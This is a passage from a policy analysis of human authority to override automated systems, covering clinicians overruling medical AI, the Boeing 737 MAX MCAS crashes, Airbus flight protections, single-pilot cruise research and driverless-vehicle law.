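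If the decline is real, it makes doctors worse at overruling the AI as well as at examining patients without it. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the highlight is less likely to notice a growth that the program has missed. The Right to Override Act wouldn't help, because its training covers how to use the software, how to overrule it and what its limits are, but not practice without it. An employer could schedule some examinations with the AI switched off, but those patients might get a slightly worse examination for the sake of later patients, so recorded cases would be better where possible.

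The Swedish trial of AI in breast screening shows that clinicians and AI can work well together. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to normal screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

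Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones a radiologist missed, were 12% less common, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. These results come from real patients, so they carry more weight for practice than results from simulated cases.

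Radiologists still decided which women to call back, so they could overrule the software on every mammogram. The trial doesn't show whether overruling it helped, because no group of women was screened by AI alone. The gain may have come from how the software divided the work, by assigning a second radiologist to the women who most needed one. That would fit the better results Vaccaro and colleagues found for divided tasks. The trial also didn't test how well the radiologists read mammograms without the AI afterwards, a concern raised by the Polish study.

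### Harmful overrides and the data that would reveal them

If many overrides are mistakes, a law that protects overrides will protect some that injure patients. The California Hospital Association made this objection for a coalition of doctors' groups, hospitals and insurers. Its letter to state senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (California Hospital Association, 2026), warned that health workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software without review, and that a hospital could become liable for correcting a clinician's error through peer review, in which colleagues examine one another's work. The association's *Bill Tracker* later described the bill as prohibiting action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed".

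That poorly described the bill the legislature finally passed. The enrolled text kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care and let an employer cite a breach of it as the real reason for a punishment. Legislators also dropped the disclosure requirements that the letter had attacked. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes how, in April, the bill still required a written notice for everyone who used or viewed the software's outputs.

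The objection has more force against the federal bill, which protects an override that is appropriate "in the judgment of the health care professional" and doesn't require that judgment to be reasonable. If a nurse misreads a chart and dismisses a correct warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the hospital could say that it disciplined her for misreading the chart. But it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have disciplined her even if no software had been involved, so a cautious hospital might do nothing.

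That test is still the right one. A hospital that disciplines everyone who misreads a chart in this way, whether or not a program warned them, can prove it from its records. If it punishes only those who contradicted the program, it is doing what the bill is meant to prevent. Congress could answer most of the objection by protecting overrides that a reasonable professional might have made and by stating that ordinary peer review isn't retaliation.

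The restriction on data is harder to defend. Suppose a hospital has 50 doctors who each override 40 recommendations a month. For 49 of them, 10% of the overrides are mistakes, and for the other doctor 50% are. The hospital then has 216 mistaken overrides out of 2,000, or 10.8%, compared with 10% if every doctor had the lower rate. Nobody would notice the difference in the total, but a list of each doctor's mistaken overrides would reveal the problem within a month or two.

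The bill's allowance for reviewing the AI doesn't solve this. A hospital could find out that doctors often reject a program's advice on kidney patients and that the patients do well, which is good evidence against the program, but one department still couldn't tell another which doctor rejects good advice. The exception for malpractice and other legal proceedings allows names, but these proceedings normally start after someone has been harmed, and many injured patients never sue. The bill also doesn't define "sharing", so read literally, it would even stop a hospital from showing doctors their own records, which is probably the least threatening way to improve their judgment.

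Still, a ban on retaliation can't fully replace the restriction on showing managers who overrides the program. A worker has to prove retaliation afterwards, against an employer with more money and better records. If managers never see who overrides what, they can't hold it against anyone, and nurses don't have to wonder whether their overrides will count against them. Giving managers the names would make it easier to find the one bad doctor, but it might make the other 49 too cautious to correct the program when it's wrong.

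A better rule would control who may see the data. A small group of clinicians with no power over pay, shifts or promotion could receive records with code numbers in place of doctors' names, compare overrides with what happened to the patients, and learn a doctor's name only if a pattern looked dangerous. They could talk to the doctor first, and go to the hospital or the licensing board if that failed. The group should look just as hard for doctors who accept bad advice from the AI, since the experiments suggest they will be at least as common as doctors who wrongly override it.

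Surgical robots would need the same arrangement, but without complete anonymity, which would make faults harder to repair. A robot can log every stop to a fraction of a second, but an engineer will often need to ask the surgeon why they pressed the button. A rule for robots should therefore let the engineer speak to the surgeon, while keeping the surgeon's number of stops from whoever schedules operations.

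## Airliners: the Boeing 737 MAX and the pilot's authority

An airline captain already has the authority that nurses' unions want for their members. US aviation law makes the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft and lets that pilot break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed while their pilots fought software that was pushing the nose down. All 346 people on board died. Both crews had switches within reach that could disconnect the software from the tail. Nobody disputed their authority to use the switches, but other conditions for a usable override were not met.

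### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If that angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

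*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, gives two reasons for MCAS. It helped the aircraft meet a rule that the controls must not get lighter as a stall approaches. It also made the MAX handle enough like older 737s that their pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

The US National Transportation Safety Board also examined the design, in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The original version worked as follows:

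1. MCAS was available when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps (the surfaces that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) fully retracted.
2. It used the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS turned the stabiliser to lower the nose.
3. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel.
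4. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released those switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

To end the cycle, a pilot had to set two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. After that, the crew could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand.

Pulling back on the control column, the natural reaction to a dropping nose, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted any electric nose-down command. Boeing designed the MAX so that this feature was disabled while MCAS was operating, because MCAS had to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up.

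During development, Boeing also raised the limit on a single MCAS command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. A full command took about nine seconds at the rate KNKT gives. Two full commands without correction were enough to move the stabiliser to its nose-down maximum.

### A safety analysis that relied on the pilot

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. This was less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification depended on how pilots would respond. Following Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, Boeing assumed that they would react within three seconds, use the trim switches to remove the force on the column, and carry out a memorised procedure if the stabiliser kept moving.

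KNKT explains that a major failure may have a probability of up to one in 100,000, while the limit for a hazardous one is one in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors. Because Boeing was confident in the pilots, it could hold the machine to a standard a hundred times looser and did not have to carry out the detailed failure analysis that might have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

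Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in a real failure. A false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing never tested the movement together with these effects. KNKT found that the tests went only up to the original limit of 0.6 degrees, whereas the NTSB reports that Boeing repeated its simulator assessment after raising the limit and kept the same classification.

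Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the crew would fully undo each movement. Boeing relied on one sensor because it expected pilots to cope if that sensor failed, but such a failure set off alarms that made it hard for them to cope.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. An earlier repair had left the replacement with an error of about 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at take-off, and MCAS began lowering the nose once the flaps were up. The first officer found the control column too heavy to hold, and an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had activated 12 times, the captain used the cutout switches to turn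 off the trim motor. He turned it on again to check, the problem returned, and he turned it off and left it off.

The crew flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. But the captain logged only the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, leaving out the stick shaker and the crew's use of the cutout switches. Someone returned the switches to normal after landing, and neither the engineer in Jakarta nor the next crew learned which action had solved the problem.

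Flight 610 left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people and the same faulty sensor on board. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS off, but retracted them about two minutes later. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain countered each activation with the trim switches and kept the aircraft at roughly the same height. Meanwhile, the first officer spent over a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and air traffic controllers gave the crew one heading after another.

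The captain, who had learned how to keep the aircraft level, then asked the first officer to take over without explaining how much nose-up trim it needed. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, so each MCAS command left the stabiliser further nose-down than the last. The force needed on the column rose from 65 pounds to 103, above the 75-pound limit that US rules set for a brief two-handed pull. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first officer took control. Poor handovers between machines and people are a known danger, but this one was between two pilots.

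The cutout switches worked on this aircraft, as the previous evening's flight had shown, so the main failure was in knowledge and diagnosis. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that it worked automatically and crews were not expected to encounter it. The procedure pilots had memorised was for a stabiliser that moved continuously, but MCAS paused whenever a pilot trimmed. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly.

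KNKT also criticises the crew. Instructors had noted the first officer's difficulties with checklists and manual flying, and the two pilots communicated badly. Another crew had survived hours earlier, but it had a third pilot watching, and its captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the sensor. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that a better crew would have saved the later flight, and a safety analysis can't count on either advantage.

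### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

By March 2019, pilots had more information. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive on false angle-of-attack readings, telling crews to set the cutout switches and leave them set. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators required operators to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

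On 10 March, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off and read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker started, and after the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. He fully reversed the next one, but the rest of the first remained. By then the pilots had diagnosed the problem well enough to stop MCAS, and they discussed the cutout switches and set them. When MCAS gave another command, the stabiliser did not move, according to AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*.

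But the cutout switches also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column while trying to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. At high speed, air pressing on the tail can make that wheel almost impossible to turn. The Air Current's *Vestigal design issue clouds 737 Max crash investigations* describes a video demonstration in which a first officer could barely move the wheel and was nearly out of breath. Training material for an early 1980s model had described a "roller coaster" technique, in which pilots repeatedly let the nose drop to take the load off the tail and turned the wheel while it was easier to move. The modern manual gave no such detail, and a crew close to the ground has little height to lose by trying it.

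About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs that moved the stabiliser, which suggests the crew had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

Investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, attributes it to MCAS. The NTSB objected that a bird had probably knocked off the sensor's vane, that Boeing had told operators about MCAS four months before the crash, and that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. French investigators also published their own comments, a step Flightradar24 calls highly unusual.

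The NTSB may be right that the aircraft was recoverable. A crew that reduced engine power and fully trimmed the aircraft before using the cutout switches would have had a much better chance of recovering. But the NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that designers should limit the consequences of human error. A designer has to ask how many ordinary crews would take these steps in the right order, at low altitude and with a false stall warning shaking the column.

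| Case | Response to the first nose-down movement | Cutout switches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Within 3 seconds, then full trim | Available but not required | Crew keeps control |
| Lion Air, 28 October | Within 2–3 seconds | Set after 3 minutes 40 seconds | Safe landing |
| Lion Air, 29 October | Pull on the column in under 2 seconds, trim after 10 | Never set | Crash |
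| Ethiopian, 10 March | Partial trim about 12 seconds after the movement began | Set, then apparently reversed | Crash |

The Lion Air pilots pulled on the column within the three seconds that Boeing had allowed, but the successful crew needed 220 seconds to diagnose the fault. Three seconds may be a fair estimate of how soon a pilot starts to resist an unexpected movement. Boeing was wrong to treat that resistance as the start of an effective override.

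### A redesign that limits the machine and restores the override

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and the FAA let it fly again on 18 November 2020. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), dated the same day, reviews the changes to MCAS. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up. In both accidents the sensors differed by several times that much, so the new software would have prevented MCAS from starting.

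MCAS also now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Air101 (2019) reported that Daniel Elwell of the FAA said the system could not operate again unless the problem had been "completely resolved". This limit stops small uncorrected movements from adding up, which is how the Lion Air crew lost control.

Finally, MCAS can never move the stabiliser so far that a pilot could not counter it by pulling on the column. This limit matters most for the override. The cutout switches remain, but a pilot no longer has to find them to survive, because the natural reaction of pulling back keeps the nose up even if the pilot has never heard of MCAS and does not know what is wrong.

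The limits and the override support each other here. Comparing the sensors prevents most false activations without the crew's help, and the limit on movement covers failures that the comparison misses, such as two sensors that are wrong by the same amount. When the sensors disagree, the aircraft flies without MCAS and so handles slightly differently near a stall. This is a minor drawback, because pilots seldom fly near a stall and would be warned of the disagreement.

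Boeing also corrected that warning, and regulators required simulator training. But a false stick shaker warning can still distract a crew for a whole flight. European rules let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. In December 2022, Congress required a way to switch off false warnings and an additional source of angle-of-attack data, on a timetable tied to the certification of a larger model.

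### Limits that a pilot cannot overpower

Airbus has gone further in limiting what pilots can do. On its airliners since the A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft within a flight envelope, a set of limits on speed, attitude and the forces on the structure. For example, the pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers stop the angle of attack from exceeding the safe maximum.

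Boeing's computer-controlled airliners, the 777 and 787, have protections too, but the pilot can overpower them. The controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and the pilot can push harder if necessary. The 737 MAX has mostly older mechanical controls, to which Boeing added MCAS. Although Boeing was known for giving pilots final authority, MCAS could move the tail too far for the pilot to counter with the control column. A manufacturer's general philosophy is therefore a poor guide to whether a pilot can overpower a particular system.

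Supporters of Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at around five times the force of gravity, twice what Airbus's software permits. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone survived. Still, an aircraft with that software might never have entered such a dive, so the case doesn't show which design is safer.

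The main argument for firm limits is that they let a frightened pilot get maximum performance from the aircraft without having to judge where the limit is. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 lost power in both engines after hitting birds and landed on the Hudson River in New York. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB found that the aircraft's protections let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. On an aircraft without such limits, a pilot who pulls too hard near the ground can cause a fatal stall.

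Airbus's accident statistics also show far fewer fatal losses of control per flight among airliners with computerised protections than among the previous generation. This is good evidence for protections in general, though newer aircraft have other improvements too. It is weaker evidence on whether the limits should be firm, because Airbus's protected group includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override.

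### Qantas Flight 72

Firm limits are dangerous when the data behind them are false. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that supply data to the flight computers began to send bursts of wrong values, including brief spikes in the angle-of-attack readings.

The A330 had three angle-of-attack sensors, and its designers had planned for such faults. If one reading suddenly differed from the others, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a second spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended. That happened on Flight 72, and the protection software pitched the aircraft sharply down as if it were about to stall.

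The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. It lost 650 feet before he regained control, and less than three minutes later it pitched down again, losing 400 feet. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The captain diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

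If the captain had been able to overpower the software, he could have shortened the dive. But he could hardly have prevented the injuries, which came from a sudden movement that nobody expected. Making the software better at rejecting bad data was a more useful remedy, and Airbus did that. Altitude also helped, because Flight 72 could safely lose 650 feet at 37,000 feet, while Lion Air's crew was struggling at around 5,000.

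The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. If the protections prevented even one fatal stall in that time, they saved more lives than were lost to this fault. The number of accidents they prevented cannot be known, but the comparison favours keeping the protections and giving pilots a way to override them when they fail.

Airbus pilots can remove the computers' firm limits by switching off some of the units that supply air data, which puts the computers in a simpler mode. As with the MAX's cutout switches, the crew has to understand the fault first. In November 2014, two frozen sensors on a Lufthansa A321 gave matching readings, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The aircraft descended about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped it, and they had to hold the stick back until they found the right unit to switch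 off. European regulators then ordered a specific emergency procedure, so crews facing the same fault no longer have to do most of the diagnosis themselves.

Falling back to the simpler mode also has a risk. On Air France Flight 447, blocked speed sensors caused the computers to turn off the protection that would normally have prevented the fatal stall.

### One pilot in the cockpit during the cruise

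Large airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. On long flights, airlines now usually carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two and letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement called extended minimum-crew operations. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot would be a further step.

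The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether the proposal to have only one pilot at the controls during cruise could be as safe as current practice. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments in which one pilot rested away from the controls for up to 150 minutes. It concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

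One difficulty is detecting that the lone pilot has become ill. In one simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, especially if the pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague can see the pilot sweating or making strange inputs, and can ask what is wrong.

A sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. Earlier research suggests that people may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure therefore barred the returning pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants in one experiment found this rule hard to follow in an emergency, particularly when the captain had been the one asleep. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeper would have to wake up, understand the situation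 and put on a mask in that time.

A lone pilot also has no one to cross-check decisions. In one simulated flight, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are a problem too, because pilots need one about every two hours on average, which is shorter than the rest period.

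Some results were favourable. Crews who dealt with an engine fire just after one pilot had woken performed no worse than other crews, although few pilots took part. Manufacturers had not disclosed details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well those systems would compensate. Their conclusion means that the idea has not been shown to be safe, which is weaker than proof that it is dangerous. Requiring proof of safety is still right, because those who want to remove a safeguard should have to show what replaces it. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless the EU also relaxed its limits on pilots' duty hours.

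EASA paused its research on single-pilot operations in June 2025. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency considers new cockpit technology necessary before it can recommend such operations. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, this includes systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic backups. The pilots' federation IFALPA then used the findings in a paper for the Assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body, arguing that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for a missing one. Pilots have jobs at stake, but the research IFALPA used came from aerospace institutes working for the regulator.

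The earlier accidents support some of their caution. An extra pilot helped the Lion Air crew that survived. Flight 72 was cruising when it pitched down, just after its first officer had left for a rest break. Because the flight carried three pilots, the captain still had a colleague beside him to help work through repeated false warnings. Under the proposed arrangement, he would have been alone until the resting pilot woke up.

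### EASA's proposed rules on AI

From November 2025 to February 2026, EASA consulted on its first detailed rules for AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The rules are meant to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation law. EASA plans another proposal to apply the general requirements to specific fields of aviation.

The rules build on a scale that EASA set out in earlier guidance. At Level 1, the software assists a person, for instance by suggesting an airport for a diversion. At Level 2, the person and the software work as a team. Level 3 is advanced automation that acts largely by itself, and the first proposal does not cover it.

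Unlike most scales of autonomy, this one specifies how much authority the person keeps. The person has full authority at Level 1 and in the lower half of Level 2, where the software carries out actions that the person directs. In the upper half of Level 2, the software can decide and act under supervision, and the person has only partial authority. In the lower half of Level 3, the person steps in only when the software raises an alert.

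This is a useful way to classify systems because it makes a manufacturer state whether the human or the machine has the final say. But it would not have revealed the problem with MCAS, because Boeing could have truthfully said that pilots could stop the software at any time. To find the problem, a regulator would have had to ask for a test in which ordinary crews tried to stop the software with all the alarms sounding.

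The proposal is also limited to software that learns from data. MCAS and the protections on Flight 72 followed fixed rules, so AI regulations would have covered neither. The requirement to test what pilots can really do therefore has to be part of ordinary aircraft certification. The NTSB recommended this in 2019, when it asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and to make manufacturers use them.

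## Driverless vehicles and the remote supervisor

Cars in several countries already carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, while airlines still cannot leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise. Road law once required a human driver who could control the vehicle at all times. Over about ten years, lawmakers first weakened that duty and then stopped requiring a driver. The person with the power to intervene may now sit in an office, supervise several vehicles and be unable to steer any of them.

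### How the Vienna Convention gave up the driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, sets common traffic rules for its member countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), a record of UN discussions, quotes the accompanying duty that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle".

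The duty caused little trouble while drivers controlled everything their cars did. By 2013 manufacturers were selling cars that could brake or stay in a lane by themselves, and it was unclear whether their drivers still met the duty. The carmakers' association, OICA, proposed new wording. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* describes the strictest reading of the old text, which counts only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate as a driver. Under that reading, a car without a steering wheel would break the treaty however safely it drove.

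An amendment in force since March 2016 gave manufacturers two ways to satisfy the treaty's duty of control. Their system could comply with the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or it could be one that "can be overridden or switched off by the driver". Only the second route requires an override, so the amendment removed the treaty's guarantee that a driver could always overrule the car. Under the first, the people who write the regulations decide how much power drivers have, and they could give drivers very little.

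However, the amendment still required a driver. The European Commission's *WG2 conclusions/recommendations on road safety* records that governments were still discussing whether the treaty now covered level 3 and 4 cars, provided a driver could take control. Under the levels defined by the engineering body SAE, a level 3 car drives itself but may prompt the driver to take over, while a level 4 car needs no such help within the area or conditions its maker has specified.

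Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, allows an automated driving system to take the place of the driver the treaty requires. UNECE (2020), the UN's regional commission for Europe, published the proposed wording, under which the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an ...". The system must comply with technical regulations and with national law on operating such vehicles. It must also carry out all real-time driving tasks, including watching the road and planning manoeuvres. The United Nations circulated the amendment to the treaty's members in January 2021 and announced its acceptance a year later.

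The UK government (2021) presented this "deeming" as a way to permit automated vehicles while respecting the substance of the treaty. But it doesn't make the software a driver with a driver's legal duties, so each country has to decide who takes those duties over. The article applies only within a country that has made such rules. It does not require anyone to supervise the vehicle or be able to stop it.

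The United States, where most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from, never joined the 1968 treaty. It belongs to a 1949 treaty that also requires a driver, but several American states have allowed driverless cars.

### Override and handover in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first international technical regulation for a car that drives itself while the person behind the wheel does something else. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres per hour, and a later version allows 130. UNECE's introduction to the regulation describes the system as "in primary control of the vehicle", but the driver can still override it.

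If the driver turns the wheel with more than a set force for more than a set time, the driver's steering takes precedence. This threshold keeps the driver from disconnecting the system by accidentally bumping the wheel with a knee. The driver's braking also takes precedence if it is harder than the system's. Pressing the accelerator may take precedence too, unless this would make the system break the regulation's requirements, such as keeping a safe distance.

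As an exception, the system may weaken or suppress a driver's action if it detects that the action is about to cause a collision. Like the limits on an Airbus, this can oppose a correct action when the data are false. For example, a car that mistakes a shadow for a lorry could resist a driver who is steering away from a real hazard.

When the system can't continue, it hands over control as follows:

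1. It issues a transition demand, a warning that tells the driver to take over. If the reason is predictable, such as the end of the motorway, the warning must come early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does nothing. If the reason is sudden, the warning comes as soon as the system detects it.
2. The system keeps driving. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning, adding something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat.
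3. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may not normally do this until at least ten seconds after the demand began, though it may act at once after a severe failure.
4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while it does so.

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking at that rate. It may then be stationary in a motorway lane, which is still unsafe, though less dangerous than continuing blind. The later version of the regulation allows lane changes during this manoeuvre, so a car capable of them can reach the hard shoulder.

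Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that a driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must check for signs of wakefulness such as blinking or deliberate movement. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the regulation specifies how long a person has to react, so researchers can compare that time with how long drivers actually take.

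### A fast takeover can be a poor one

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task. They responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

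Ten seconds looks generous on these figures, although most of the drivers were in simulators, wide awake and expecting something to happen. Studies with longer average times also had more variation in those times. A car that allows enough time for the average driver with a phone will therefore give some drivers with phones much less time than they need.

A larger problem is that the studies usually count a takeover as complete when the driver first steers or brakes. This shows that the driver has reacted, but not that they know about a motorcycle in the next lane. Urgency makes people react faster but doesn't help them understand more. When Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, the drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally made worse decisions.

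Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers also need around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automation switches off. A car at 130 kilometres per hour travels more than a kilometre in that time. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let drivers take over without time pressure, the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so.

Ten seconds is thus enough for most people to take hold of the wheel, but not always enough for them to drive well afterwards. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX when it assumed that a pilot's first pull on the controls was the start of an effective response. For road vehicles, the remedy is either to have the car keep helping for a while after the handover or to build one that never needs to hand over.

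### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany chose the second remedy in July 2021, a year before Article 34 bis took effect. It amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles on public roads, in operating areas that the authorities have approved. In place of the driver, the law requires a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not drive the vehicle and does not have to watch it continuously.

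Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street and the only way past is across a solid white line. The driverless vehicle may not break traffic law on its own initiative, so it stops in what the law calls a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends data about the scene. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger anyone. Once the supervisor approves, the vehicle drives round the van by itself.

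In some other situations that the software can't resolve, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. The vehicle must first check whether the manoeuvre would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic. If it would, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stay in or return to its minimal risk condition. The vehicle also enters that condition if it loses the radio link to the supervisor.

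The supervisor can therefore always deactivate the vehicle but can't always make it move. This is sensible where a stationary vehicle is mostly harmless, as on a quiet street, but it would be bad on a level crossing, where the supervisor may need the vehicle to move and the software may be wrong about why it shouldn't. Like the supervisor of a driverless warehouse truck, the German supervisor can't force the vehicle past an obstacle that only its sensors detect, so somebody has to go to the vehicle.

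In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for manoeuvres that break a traffic rule and a switch for everything else. The gate is the stronger power here because the vehicle stands still while it waits, so the supervisor can take as long to decide as the traffic behind will tolerate. As a switch, the supervisor mostly depends on the vehicle to report a problem, which the law requires it to do early enough for the supervisor to act.

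A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in a relevant field, such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. They also need training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. These are high requirements for someone who will spend much of a shift judging traffic scenes, such as whether a van is blocking the road. An engineer may understand a sensor fault better than a bus driver would, but an engineering degree doesn't show that someone can judge a traffic scene well from a screen. A practical test on recorded scenes would be more relevant and would let more people qualify.

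The law sets no fixed number of vehicles per supervisor, but it limits the risk that the supervisor will take the blame for an accident. The vehicle's keeper is liable to victims without proof of fault and must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025. A remote driver steers and brakes from a control station and, unlike the technical supervisor, has a driver's responsibilities.

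### The UN's global rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two texts with much the same technical content. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, one is a UN Regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as Japan and EU members. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides what to incorporate and reports its reasons if it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

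The binding text, UN Regulation 185, is not in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a different expected date, about a month after the vote.

Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on a safety case, monitoring in service and the company's safety management than on pass-or-fail tests. No fixed set of tests could cover everything that happens on a road. The drawback of this approach is that approval depends heavily on how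 well an authority can find flaws in a manufacturer's argument.

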